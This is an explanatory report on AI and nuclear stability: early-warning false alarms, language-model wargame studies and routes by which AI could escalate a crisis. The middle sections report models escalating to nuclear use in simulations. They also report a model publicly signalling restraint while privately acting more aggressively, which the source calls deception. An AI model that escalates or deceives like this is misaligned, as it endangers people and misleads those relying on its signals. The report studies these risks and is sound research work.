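| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Apparently, a backup satellite with a different view | Recognition of reflections, once the new system had recorded enough of them |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | New procedures for announcing launches | A match with Norway's notice, if someone had loaded it |

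AI could plausibly have helped with some of these false alarms, especially those in 1983 and 1995. But once people understood each cause, fairly simple changes dealt with it. The case for AI is stronger for the routine detections that officers sort through every day than for the rare alarms that escalated furthest.

### Almost no attacks to learn from

Software can learn what one missile looks like from test launches, but not what a real attack looks like, with hundreds of missiles, jamming and damaged sensors, because there has never been one. Messmer adds that data from a nuclear crisis is scarce and may differ from peacetime data, so a model could misread signals when they matter most. The shortage of data is therefore much worse for software that judges whether an enemy intends to attack than for software that recognises a rocket plume.

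Engineers can fill the gap in training data with simulations, but the 1979 alarm shows a danger. The false data on the screens came from a simulated attack. A model trained on similar simulations might have given that data an extremely high score, because it would have matched the training examples almost perfectly. A check with the satellites and radars themselves exposed the error.

Simulations also contain only what their designers thought of. Wright stresses that nobody considered the moon when designing the Thule radar, and the problem was discovered only once the radar was in use. A learned filter could fail in the same way when a new type of rocket or an unusual reflection appears, either raising a false alarm or dismissing a real missile.

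### Deception, shared errors and confidence

The calculation treats false alarms as random, but an enemy or a hacker could choose when to cause one. Wainstein and colleagues noted that an attacker could "spoof" the early warning radars. Someone who wanted to provoke a war could plant false data during a crisis, when even one sensor's warning would look credible. An attacker could also make real missiles resemble signals that the software had learned to ignore. Hart and Goldwater worried about a related trick, in which stray data confuses officers just before a real attack.

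Several AI models may also share an error. Higgins suggests using models trained on different sets of data, which would help if the sets really differ. If every set includes the same simulations, or all the models receive the same corrupted feed, their agreement is weak evidence that a warning is real. In the illustrative example, a shared fault cut the chance that a joint warning was real from 50% to 1%, and making each sensor ten times better would not fix that.

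The differences between displays in the old warning system had some value. In 1980 they were one of the clues that the missiles did not exist, and officers would not have had that clue if one AI program had put the same wrong picture on every screen. The differences also carried a risk. In 1985 Bowsher criticised NORAD and the other command centres for processing the same data differently, since they could reach different assessments, which officers would certainly not want in a real attack.

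A high confidence score can mislead too. Suppose engineers train a model on equal numbers of simulated attacks and quiet days, and it then gives a warning with 99.9% confidence. If that score is accurate for the training mixture, the data are 999 times more likely in an attack than on a quiet day. But if the real chance of an attack before the warning is one in a million, the chance after it is only about 0.1%. An officer who read "99.9%" as the chance of an attack would overestimate it about a thousandfold. The score that Thule's system reportedly gave in 1960 may have encouraged the same mistake.

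Including intelligence in the score can also lead the officer to count the same evidence twice. If the program has already raised its estimate because of a crisis, and the officer raises it again for the same reason, a correct estimate of 50% would become 99.9% with the numbers above. To avoid this, the officer would have to know what went into the score, which is difficult when nobody can inspect the model's reasoning.

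*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes judging such systems by the overall chance of an accidental launch, and suggests a limit of one in ten million a year. Suppose an AI system produces false threat data once in ten years. Automatic checks miss one in 100 of these errors, officers miss one in 100 of those, and a leader orders a launch on one in 100 of the warnings that get through. Multiplying these rates gives one in ten million a year, exactly the limit. But if the officers rely on the same data as the automatic checks, and so miss every error the checks miss, the risk is 100 times higher.

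Nobody could confirm such small probabilities by watching the system at work. Even showing with 95% confidence that a joint false alarm happens less than once in a million days would take about three million days without one, or more than 8,000 years. Engineers can simulate millions of days much faster, but that tests the software only against the faults they have thought to simulate. Saltini and Pan accept that the risk may be impossible to measure with confidence.

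## Do language models escalate in simulated crises?

Most language models tested have escalated in at least some simulated crises. In these tests, researchers give a model the role of a national leader or adviser and record what it chooses. How often models choose nuclear weapons depends heavily on the design of the test. GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers in one study and in almost every answer in another.

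### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which eight imaginary countries interacted for 14 simulated days. One language model played all eight, each with its own history and goals. Every day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and a second model summarised the consequences. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, and ran the game ten times for each of five models in each of three starting situations.

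All five models escalated at the start, even when no country had attacked another, and some later escalations were sudden and hard to predict. Nuclear attacks were rare for the four models that had gone through human-feedback training, in which people rate a model's answers and it learns to produce answers they prefer. When the game began peacefully, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear attack, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in about 0.2% of their actions. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without this training, did so in about 7%, and its explanation for one attack included the words "We have it! Let's use it."

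Rivera and colleagues had no human players to compare the models with. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security specialists, who played through a US–China crisis near Taiwan in 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated whole teams playing the same game, which had no nuclear options. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o.

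The models were more aggressive than people in only some respects. In the first move, they were more inclined than people to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more inclined to use a new AI weapon for targeting. Human teams that began with de-escalatory actions still chose aggressive ones in the second move 65% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-4o. A model that escalates in a game may therefore be doing roughly what people would do.

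However, the models simulated particular people poorly. Describing every simulated player as a strict pacifist, or as an "aggressive sociopath", did not significantly change the teams' choices. Newer models have since replaced all the models used in both studies.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play two-player games as the leaders of nuclear-armed superpowers competing for territory. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. Every game between different models had a winner.

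In each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next action. It then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides acted at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Payne ranked them on a numerical scale but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

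The table shows how often each model reached Payne's nuclear thresholds. Tactical nuclear weapons are for use on the battlefield, while strategic ones can destroy an enemy's cities and nuclear forces.

| Share of the model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

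At least one side crossed the tactical threshold in 95% of games. This may overstate actual use, because Payne counted every action ranked at or above that level, and some of the higher-ranked actions were only threats. The samples are also small. The percentages are consistent with each model appearing 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself, so one appearance changes a model's percentage by about seven points.

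Models sometimes became less violent when they were losing, but no model ever chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest action they chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of actions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions for which Payne could observe a response.

GPT-5.2 escalated far more often when the game had a deadline. In games without a deadline, it crossed the tactical threshold 17% of the time and lost all four games against other models. It crossed the threshold in every game with a deadline and won six out of eight. A safety test without a deadline would therefore have made it look restrained. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as a struggle for a regime's survival, so the scenarios may explain part of the change.

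Public signals poorly predicted what a model would do when the stakes were high. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at nuclear levels it went further than it had announced in 60–70% of cases. Payne calls this deliberate deception, and calls Gemini, which was unpredictable throughout, a "madman". Some of this may come from the roles, since Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and Gemini repeatedly cited that reputation when explaining its moves.

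### What the accidents changed

Payne's game also included random accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident was told it was unintended.

Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars came from such accidents. In one game it had chosen a final nuclear warning, and in the other an expanded nuclear campaign, which it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of full nuclear war, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike.

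The LessWrong critique *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that the accidents could only make actions more severe, that they happened 46 times in 21 games, and that Payne included them in the models' totals. This is a fair objection to comparing the models on full nuclear war, where accidents caused two of the three cases. It matters less for the other results, because the accidents affected about 7% of actions and can't explain why no model made a concession. They may have had indirect effects, though, since an opponent would have seen each accident as a deliberate attack or threat.

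### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models for advice on single decisions instead of having them play a game. The researchers, from CSIS and Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, about half on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They inserted the names of real countries and, in some versions, sentences saying that the country's survival was in danger and raising the possibility of a nuclear strike. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

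In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers recommending a nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This gap may reflect differences in nuclear doctrine rather than bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The extra sentences about survival and a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect than the choice of country, raising the rate significantly for only three models, by four to eight percentage points.

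Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it declined to cooperate on nuclear arms control more often than five of the other seven models. The limited choice of answers probably exaggerates how often models refuse to cooperate. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a few arms-control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

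The models often changed their advice when the researchers repeated a question, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts. This is a strict test, because a model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row only 44% of the time (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). More worryingly, on 24% of prompts the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be different.

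Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation prompts, giving five identical answers on 72% of them, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

### Why do the results on nuclear use differ so much?

Payne's results differ from the benchmark's partly because Payne reported the share of games with at least one nuclear use, while the benchmark reported the share of answers. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 choices between them. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games (1 − 0.98³¹) would include at least one. A low rate per answer can therefore become a high rate per game, although 47% is still far below Payne's 95%.

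The goals also differed. Payne's models competed to win against an opponent, and some of their instructions encouraged aggression. One instruction included the line "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude cited as a reason to press its advantage. In the benchmark, models only had to give a recommendation, with no score to win and no opponent who would respond.

The lists of options may also matter. Payne's list included several levels of nuclear action below full nuclear war, so a limited strike could look like a middle course. The benchmark had only one option for using nuclear weapons, at the top of a list of five.

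A third design produced far more nuclear use than the other two. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of an imaginary board game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, the instructions said the leadership expected to win, and the prompt did not mention civilians. Launching guaranteed victory, so a launch in this setting may show only that a model understood the rules of the game.

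All three studies tested GPT-5.2, so the choice of model alone can't explain the contrast. Payne's results are in the first two rows of the table, Touchent's are in the third and the benchmark's are in the last.

| Task | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Beat a nuclear-armed opponent, no deadline | Crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of games |
| Beat a nuclear-armed opponent before a deadline | Crossed the tactical threshold in 100% of games |
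| Win a board game against an opponent that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of answers |
| Recommend one of five options to a real country | Under 2% of answers |

Experiments with simpler games confirm that the rules can have a very large effect. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had pairs of models repeatedly choose whether to attack or do nothing. A model did best by attacking while the other did nothing, and worst by doing nothing while the other attacked. Conflict broke out in 65% of games. Adding a third player raised this to 81%, and telling the models that the game would last exactly ten rounds raised it to 100%. Letting them exchange messages lowered it to 42.5%. Each version had 80 games across four models. This makes the study better evidence than Payne's that a known end point encourages aggression, though the game is much less realistic.

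The benchmark is closer to how a military staff would probably use a model, because officers mostly ask for advice rather than telling the model to win a game. But a real crisis unfolds over many exchanges with an opponent, as in Payne's tournament. Neither study gives a rate that can be applied to a real crisis.

### Wording, language and free-form advice

Multiple-choice answers may hide how much a model's advice varies. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) had five older models advise a president in their own words, in a crisis modelled on one over Taiwan. They collected 20 answers to the same prompt and scored the difference between every pair, from about 0 for identical texts to 1 for unrelated ones. In a separate check, replacing words with synonyms produced an average score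 of 0.08, and changing the meaning produced 0.37. All five models gave answers that varied far more than a change of wording would explain.

The researchers also set the models' "temperature", which controls how random their output is, to zero. Prompts that meant the same thing but used different words still produced different advice. For most of the models, rewording the prompt changed the advice more than randomness had. Two officers who phrase the same question differently could therefore get different advice even at temperature zero. Both plans may be sensible, but an officer who sees only one can't compare them.

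The language of the prompt can also affect how often a model launches. When Touchent's imaginary country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. When the sides were level, it launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Five of the other models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

To find the cause, Touchent returned to the game in which the country was already winning, kept the prompt in English and told Sonnet which language to reason in. Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese, so a faulty translation of the prompt can't be the main explanation. Adding the instruction to write out all its analysis in English had raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, which should worry anyone who writes prompts for such systems.

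Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, and that the models learned this association. Sonnet used moral language more often in Japanese, and its English answers that contained moral language rarely ended in a launch. The explanation is plausible but unproven. Models are also not always more restrained in languages other than English. In the winning position, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of English runs, 13% of Japanese runs, and 100% of French and Portuguese runs. Testing a model only in English could therefore miss that it launches more or less often in other languages.

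### Can better instructions reduce escalation?

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the game by Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral 7B, and tried several simple changes. The most effective was having the model write about ways to de-escalate before acting. This lowered the average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear attacks, which had already been rare. Cutting the temperature almost to zero lowered the score by 48%. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered it by only 8%.

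Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results support the narrower conclusion that a short instruction can change a small model's behaviour in this game. They ran ten simulations of each version. They did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a country that gave up everything could have scored very well.

All eight countries also received the same calming instruction, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a restrained adviser faces an aggressive opponent. Payne's tournament suggests that the restrained side could lose, since GPT-5.2 lost every time it mostly held back in a game against another model. But those games had winners, and in a real crisis it may be worth losing territory to avoid a nuclear war.

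Nobody has established why models escalate, and a lasting remedy depends on the answer. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute escalation to the texts that models are trained on. Scholars have written a lot about threats and resolve, but much less about how to accept a defeat or end a limited nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts don't appear in the training data. Rivera and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation, but neither group tested it by training a model on different texts.

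Payne thinks that human-feedback training made GPT-5.2 less likely to escalate, but that a deadline could overcome this effect. The high rate of nuclear attacks by GPT-4-Base, which lacked this training, fits the idea that it restrains models. But outsiders don't know enough about how companies trained their models to separate the effect of human feedback from other causes.

### What the tests leave out

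There is very little evidence on how people would behave in the same nuclear scenarios. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues included human players. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide evidence about models, not about human decisions in a nuclear crisis. Without a human comparison, it is unclear whether recommending a nuclear threat in 8% or 23% of answers is unusually aggressive.

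*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial comparison between models and people in non-nuclear crises. Six models received the same briefings and options as groups of American students in four simulations. The models matched the students' choices 25–54% of the time in the first round and 16–33% in the second. With three to six options per decision, random guessing would match about 17–33% of the time, so the second-round agreement was no better than chance. However, only one group of students seems to have made each decision, and another group might have disagreed with the first as often as the models did.

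Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, but the models' stated reasons were mostly cooperation and stability. An officer should therefore not take a model's reassuring language as a sign that the action it recommends is mild.

None of these studies tested newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which Vals AI included in its targeting tests. They also did not test the systems that armed forces use, such as Thunderforge. A single added instruction raised Claude's launch rate from 40% to 93%, so results from a general-purpose chatbot may be weak evidence of whether such a system would escalate.

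These experiments don't show whether a model's advice changes what people decide, which is the most important gap in the evidence. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that models already advise human strategists. None of the experiments measured whether officials given a model's recommendation escalated more than officials without one. In a wargame described in NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives, but it did not advise them. The nearest evidence is the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, in which cadets sometimes followed wrong advice about whether an aircraft was hostile. That task is very different from deciding whether to threaten a nuclear attack.

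A proper test of whether AI advice makes officials more likely to escalate would need many participants. If officials threatened nuclear force in 10% of decisions without AI advice and 15% with it, researchers would need about 680 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The largest comparison of language models with experts so far, by Lamparth and colleagues, had 48 teams.

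## Could AI turn a crisis into a nuclear war?

In most theories of how AI could help start a nuclear war, a person still gives the order to launch, but AI changes what that person knows, how long they have to decide, or how much they fear losing their weapons. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, asks whether such changes would give either side a reason to strike first in a crisis. He finds reasonable arguments for both answers, and too little evidence to support even a weak empirical claim.

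| Proposed route | What it assumes | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders have less time | They respond to speed by loosening control over nuclear weapons | One wargame produced conventional escalation; the nuclear step is conjecture |
| A rival misreads an unmanned system | It takes a malfunction or programmed reaction for a deliberate order | The same wargame; real drone incidents have not led to nuclear use |
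| AI surveillance exposes missiles and submarines | Tracking becomes good enough, or seems good enough, for a disarming first strike | Conjecture, though drones have destroyed bombers on the ground |
| A third party spreads false information | Leaders act on it before anyone checks | False reports have misled officials, but no known case moved nuclear forces |
| A state automates a nuclear threat | The other side believes a machine will carry it out | Survey experiments give some support; no known case |
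| Information overwhelms leaders | They misjudge even accurate reports | Surveys show the misjudgement, but without AI |

### Less time to decide

AI could shorten warning times by helping missiles avoid radar. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that boost-glide weapons could reduce a leader's warning time to fewer than ten minutes, down from 15 to 30. A rocket launches the weapon, which then glides towards its target and manoeuvres around defences, partly using AI. A radar can detect an object at an altitude of 50 kilometres only when it is within about 800 kilometres. At five kilometres a second, the weapon would cover that distance in under three minutes.

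But infrared satellites should still detect the rocket at launch. A country with good satellites would mainly lose early confirmation from radar and some information about the target, while a country that relies on radar could lose most of its warning.

AI could also hurry leaders by speeding up the conventional war around them. Horowitz describes leaders who fear they will lose or die before they can make a reasoned decision. Such leaders might adopt launch on warning or give commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons.

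In the extreme case, automated systems would react to each other faster than people could step in. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* calls this a "flash war". *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) compares it to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. The market recovered, but the damage from a nuclear strike could not be reversed.

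Faster fighting won't necessarily make leaders loosen their control over nuclear weapons. Horowitz points out that nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat, since that is when they would be most likely to consider using nuclear weapons.

### Misreading an unmanned system

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a RAND study by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020), tested some of these ideas in a wargame about a future conflict in East Asia. In the game, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, in which a side deliberately takes a step that provokes a stronger reaction than it intended.

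To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had. That could be a poor signal in a real crisis, because an opponent can't see a software setting. A drone that needs human approval to fire looks the same as one that will fire at anything that comes close. The game also suggested that manned systems may deter better than unmanned ones.

This was one exploratory game about conventional war, and Wong and colleagues recommended playing more scenarios. It shows that fast machines could cause such escalation, but not how often they would or whether the escalation would lead to the use of nuclear weapons.

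The risk of escalation also depends on whose forces are hit. When Patriot missiles shot down American and British jets in 2003, the two governments could find out from their own side that the shootdowns were mistakes. A rival that lost a jet to the same fault would have to decide whether to believe an apology.

### Could AI find hidden missiles and submarines?

Nuclear deterrence depends largely on second-strike forces, weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could be used to retaliate. Many countries protect some of these weapons by moving them on trucks or in submarines. If AI could find them all, the country that owned them might feel it had to use them early or lose them. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, told the World Economic Forum (2018) that autonomous systems "don't need to kill people to undermine stability".

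Drones could watch roads and forests for missile trucks while software combined their pictures with satellite images. But Horowitz argues that finding a truck doesn't guarantee destroying it. At 40 km/h, a truck can travel 20 kilometres during the half-hour flight of an intercontinental missile, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. A drone already circling nearby might need only a minute to reach it, which would reduce the area to about 1.4 square kilometres.

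The attacker would also have to hit nearly every truck at about the same time. Suppose a country has 50 launchers, and its enemy has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 50 is only about 8% (0.95⁵⁰), and two or three would survive on average. The likelihood of survivors is a strong reason not to attack. But if the enemy's chance of destroying each launcher was 80% a few years earlier, the country could have expected ten to survive then, so it might reasonably feel much less safe now.

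In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials disagree about how long submarines can stay hidden. Chris McGuire doubts that anything hundreds of feet long can avoid being found as detection improves, and would not count on it even for the next five to ten years. Pranay Vaddi does not think AI is close to making submarines easy to find, but says that even a 10% increase in risk might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces.

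Horowitz gives technical reasons to doubt that underwater drones could track submarines. The drones have little room for batteries and sensors, and radio signals travel poorly through seawater, which makes it hard to report a submarine's position in real time. Even watching the narrow passages that some submarines must use would take very many sensors. Better software alone would not solve these problems, and a navy could also use AI to help its submarines hide.

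### Drone attacks on radars and bombers

Ukraine has attacked parts of Russia's nuclear warning system and nuclear forces with drones. On 23 May 2024, drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia, and a few days later a drone attacked a second radar near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan. The United States told Ukraine it was concerned about the attacks. Russia's published nuclear policy already allowed it to use nuclear weapons in response to attacks on military sites that would undermine its ability to retaliate.

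On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from lorries parked near Russian air bases, hitting bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and half of those destroyed. According to the security service, people flew the drones remotely, and AI took over if a drone lost its signal. There is no good public evidence that AI played a part in the radar attacks.

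Russia did not use nuclear weapons after any of these attacks, so an attack on nuclear forces does not automatically lead to nuclear war. But three cases can rule out only a very high risk. If each attack had a 10% chance of leading to nuclear use, there would still be a 73% chance (0.9³) that none of the three would.

The circumstances may also have helped. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and Russia still had submarines and land-based missiles, so it had little reason to fear that a disarming strike was under way. The same attack by a nuclear power, or against a country with a small arsenal, could be far more dangerous.

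*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* identifies a related problem with warning systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An attacker may want to blind a radar only to get its conventional missiles through, but the radar's owner has to consider that the attacker may be preparing a nuclear strike.

### From a stray drone to a raised alert

Suppose a nuclear-armed country is at war with a neighbour that has no nuclear weapons but receives help from a rival nuclear power. A drone on its way to a fuel depot loses satellite navigation. Its software mistakes the power plant of an early-warning radar for the depot, and the drone attacks the plant.

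| Time | What happens | How software could speed up the alert | How software could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10 | The radar goes dark | A fixed rule treats the loss of any warning radar as the start of an attack | A fault monitor reports a power failure, and satellites show no launches |
| 2:14 | Officers ask who did it and why | A program names the rival as the likely planner because it gives the neighbour satellite images | A replay of the drone's track shows that it was heading for the depot |
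| 2:20 | Officers look for other signs | A program links the strike to two of the rival's bombers, which took off at 2:05 | The program adds that such bombers fly two nights a week |
| 2:30 | A commander considers the options | A language model drafts three plans, all of which raise the alert | It adds a fourth, to cover the gap with another radar and wait |
| 2:45 | Mobile launchers leave their garages | The rival's image-recognition software spots them, and the rival raises its own alert | Software flags the likely reaction beforehand, so the commander phones the rival first |

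The reports that speed up the alert can all be true. The bombers really did take off, for example, but the officers also need to know how unusual that is. If bombers fly two nights in seven anyway, and would certainly fly in a real attack, seeing them multiplies the odds of an attack by only 3.5. Odds of 1 in 100,000 would rise to 3.5 in 100,000.

The same AI programs could worsen a crisis or help calm it, depending on their instructions. A program that only looks for signs of attack will usually find some, while one that also looks for innocent explanations might calm officers. It also matters whether the alert level rises automatically unless someone objects, or only after someone approves it.

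### False information

In 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too, and Israel's defence ministry then said the story was false. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) uses the case to revive the Cold War idea of "catalytic" nuclear war, in which a third party provokes a war between two nuclear powers.

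AI did not cause that incident, but Johnson expects it to make such deception easier. AI could also help less skilled attackers break into warning systems. AI Frontiers reports that American and Pakistani leaders have since reacted to and spread AI-generated images online. Misleading a politician on social media is still much easier than deceiving a warning system that checks satellite data against radar data.

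A more serious case came in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship. The report was "entirely false", according to the CNN investigation summarised in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026). An analyst had used AI and misidentified the cargo, and military aircraft were already in the air before anyone discovered the mistake. One of CNN's sources believed the incident "almost started a war".

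CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and it is not clear how the analyst used AI or how the error was discovered. No account suggests that a third party planted the information. Boarding a ship is also a long way from nuclear war. But this is probably the clearest public example of AI contributing to a near-confrontation between nuclear powers, and the error arose in ordinary intelligence work rather than nuclear warning.

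Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there were bad intelligence officers before AI. But she thinks AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

### Automated nuclear threats

A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. An automated launch system could make a nuclear threat more believable in the same way, because the leader who switched it on would have given up some control over whether to fire.

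A nuclear threat can work without being certain. Suppose *p* is the chance that the enemy will launch, *C* is the harm from a nuclear strike and *V* is the value of what the target would give up by backing down. On this simple calculation, the target does better to back down if *p* × *C* is greater than *V*. If *C* is 100 times *V*, a chance of launch above 1% is enough to make backing down the better choice.

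Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on British members of parliament and two representative samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia threatened NATO countries such as Britain with a nuclear attack if they came to Estonia's aid. In some versions an automated system would carry out the threat, and in others people kept control.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a later article by Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), reports that automation made the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would launch. It made members of parliament nine points more likely to support backing down, although they did not, on average, find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members of parliament may have felt less sure of their estimates because the technology is new and nobody can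 bargain with a computer.

The experiment is the best direct evidence on automated nuclear threats, but its participants were told that the system existed. A real government would have to convince its enemy of this without revealing the code, which would be very difficult because the enemy would know that the government had a reason to bluff. Few members of parliament would have a say in the real decision, and a survey cannot reproduce the pressure of a crisis.

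False alarms would also be a practical problem for an automated system meant to protect a conquest. Perimeter's sensors looked for nuclear explosions, which are fairly distinctive. A system protecting an invasion of Estonia would have to distinguish a NATO intervention from an exercise or a supply convoy, and a mistake could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent. No country is publicly known to have made such a threat.

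### Too much information

In their Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that AI could contribute to nuclear war even if all its reports were true. Warnings and images may arrive faster than leaders can digest them. People also tend to respond less to each additional death as the death toll rises, which Slovic and Lin call psychic numbing. In one of their hypothetical cases, AI correctly detects moving missile launchers, and a worried official sees this as a possible sign of preparation for an attack.

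A survey asked nearly 3,000 American adults to imagine a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. They could continue the war or end it sooner with a nuclear strike on a city, which would prevent further deaths among American troops. Support for the strike was 31.6% when it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% when it would kill two million.

Participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but about 35% chose the smaller one, so 40% now chose a strike. The comparison helped people notice the difference in deaths, but it also made killing 100,000 people look moderate. A planning program could have the same effect by listing a very destructive option beside a smaller one.

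The survey questioned members of the public, not leaders who would have to live with the result. It supports the claim about human judgement, but it did not involve AI, so it is not evidence for the claim that AI would make this worse.

Simulations could influence leaders in a similar way. The Pentagon's Irregular Warfare Center warns that if AI recommends a pre-emptive strike in six out of ten simulations, planners may use that number in their real assessments. The number would be a poor guide, because small changes to a simulation's rules can greatly change how often language models escalate.

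### Why AI might lower the risk

Leaders have good reasons not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. They generally want to decide for themselves whether to use them, and armed forces want their equipment to work. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military and reports that none of the requests involved nuclear decisions. Such a study might not capture secret projects, but the result fits Chinese leaders' strong preference for central control.

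In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), Scharre and Depp revisited their 2024 analysis and concluded that nuclear AI is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear projects continue, such as AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack. If Scharre and Depp are right, an accident inside the nuclear system is less likely in the near future. Their assessment is less reassuring about conventional intelligence, where the false report about the Chinese ship arose.

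Besides buying leaders time to decide, AI could give them better information. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Vaddi suggests that during a war, AI could show that a target no longer existed, so nobody needed to strike it. McGuire considers a ban on AI throughout NC3 "profoundly wrong" because AI could greatly improve warning. He adds that AI can help expose false information as well as create it.

Too little trust in AI can also be dangerous. Horowitz expects armed forces to overestimate a new technology at first, then distrust it after accidents, even as it improves. An officer who distrusted the software might ignore it when it had correctly identified a false alarm.

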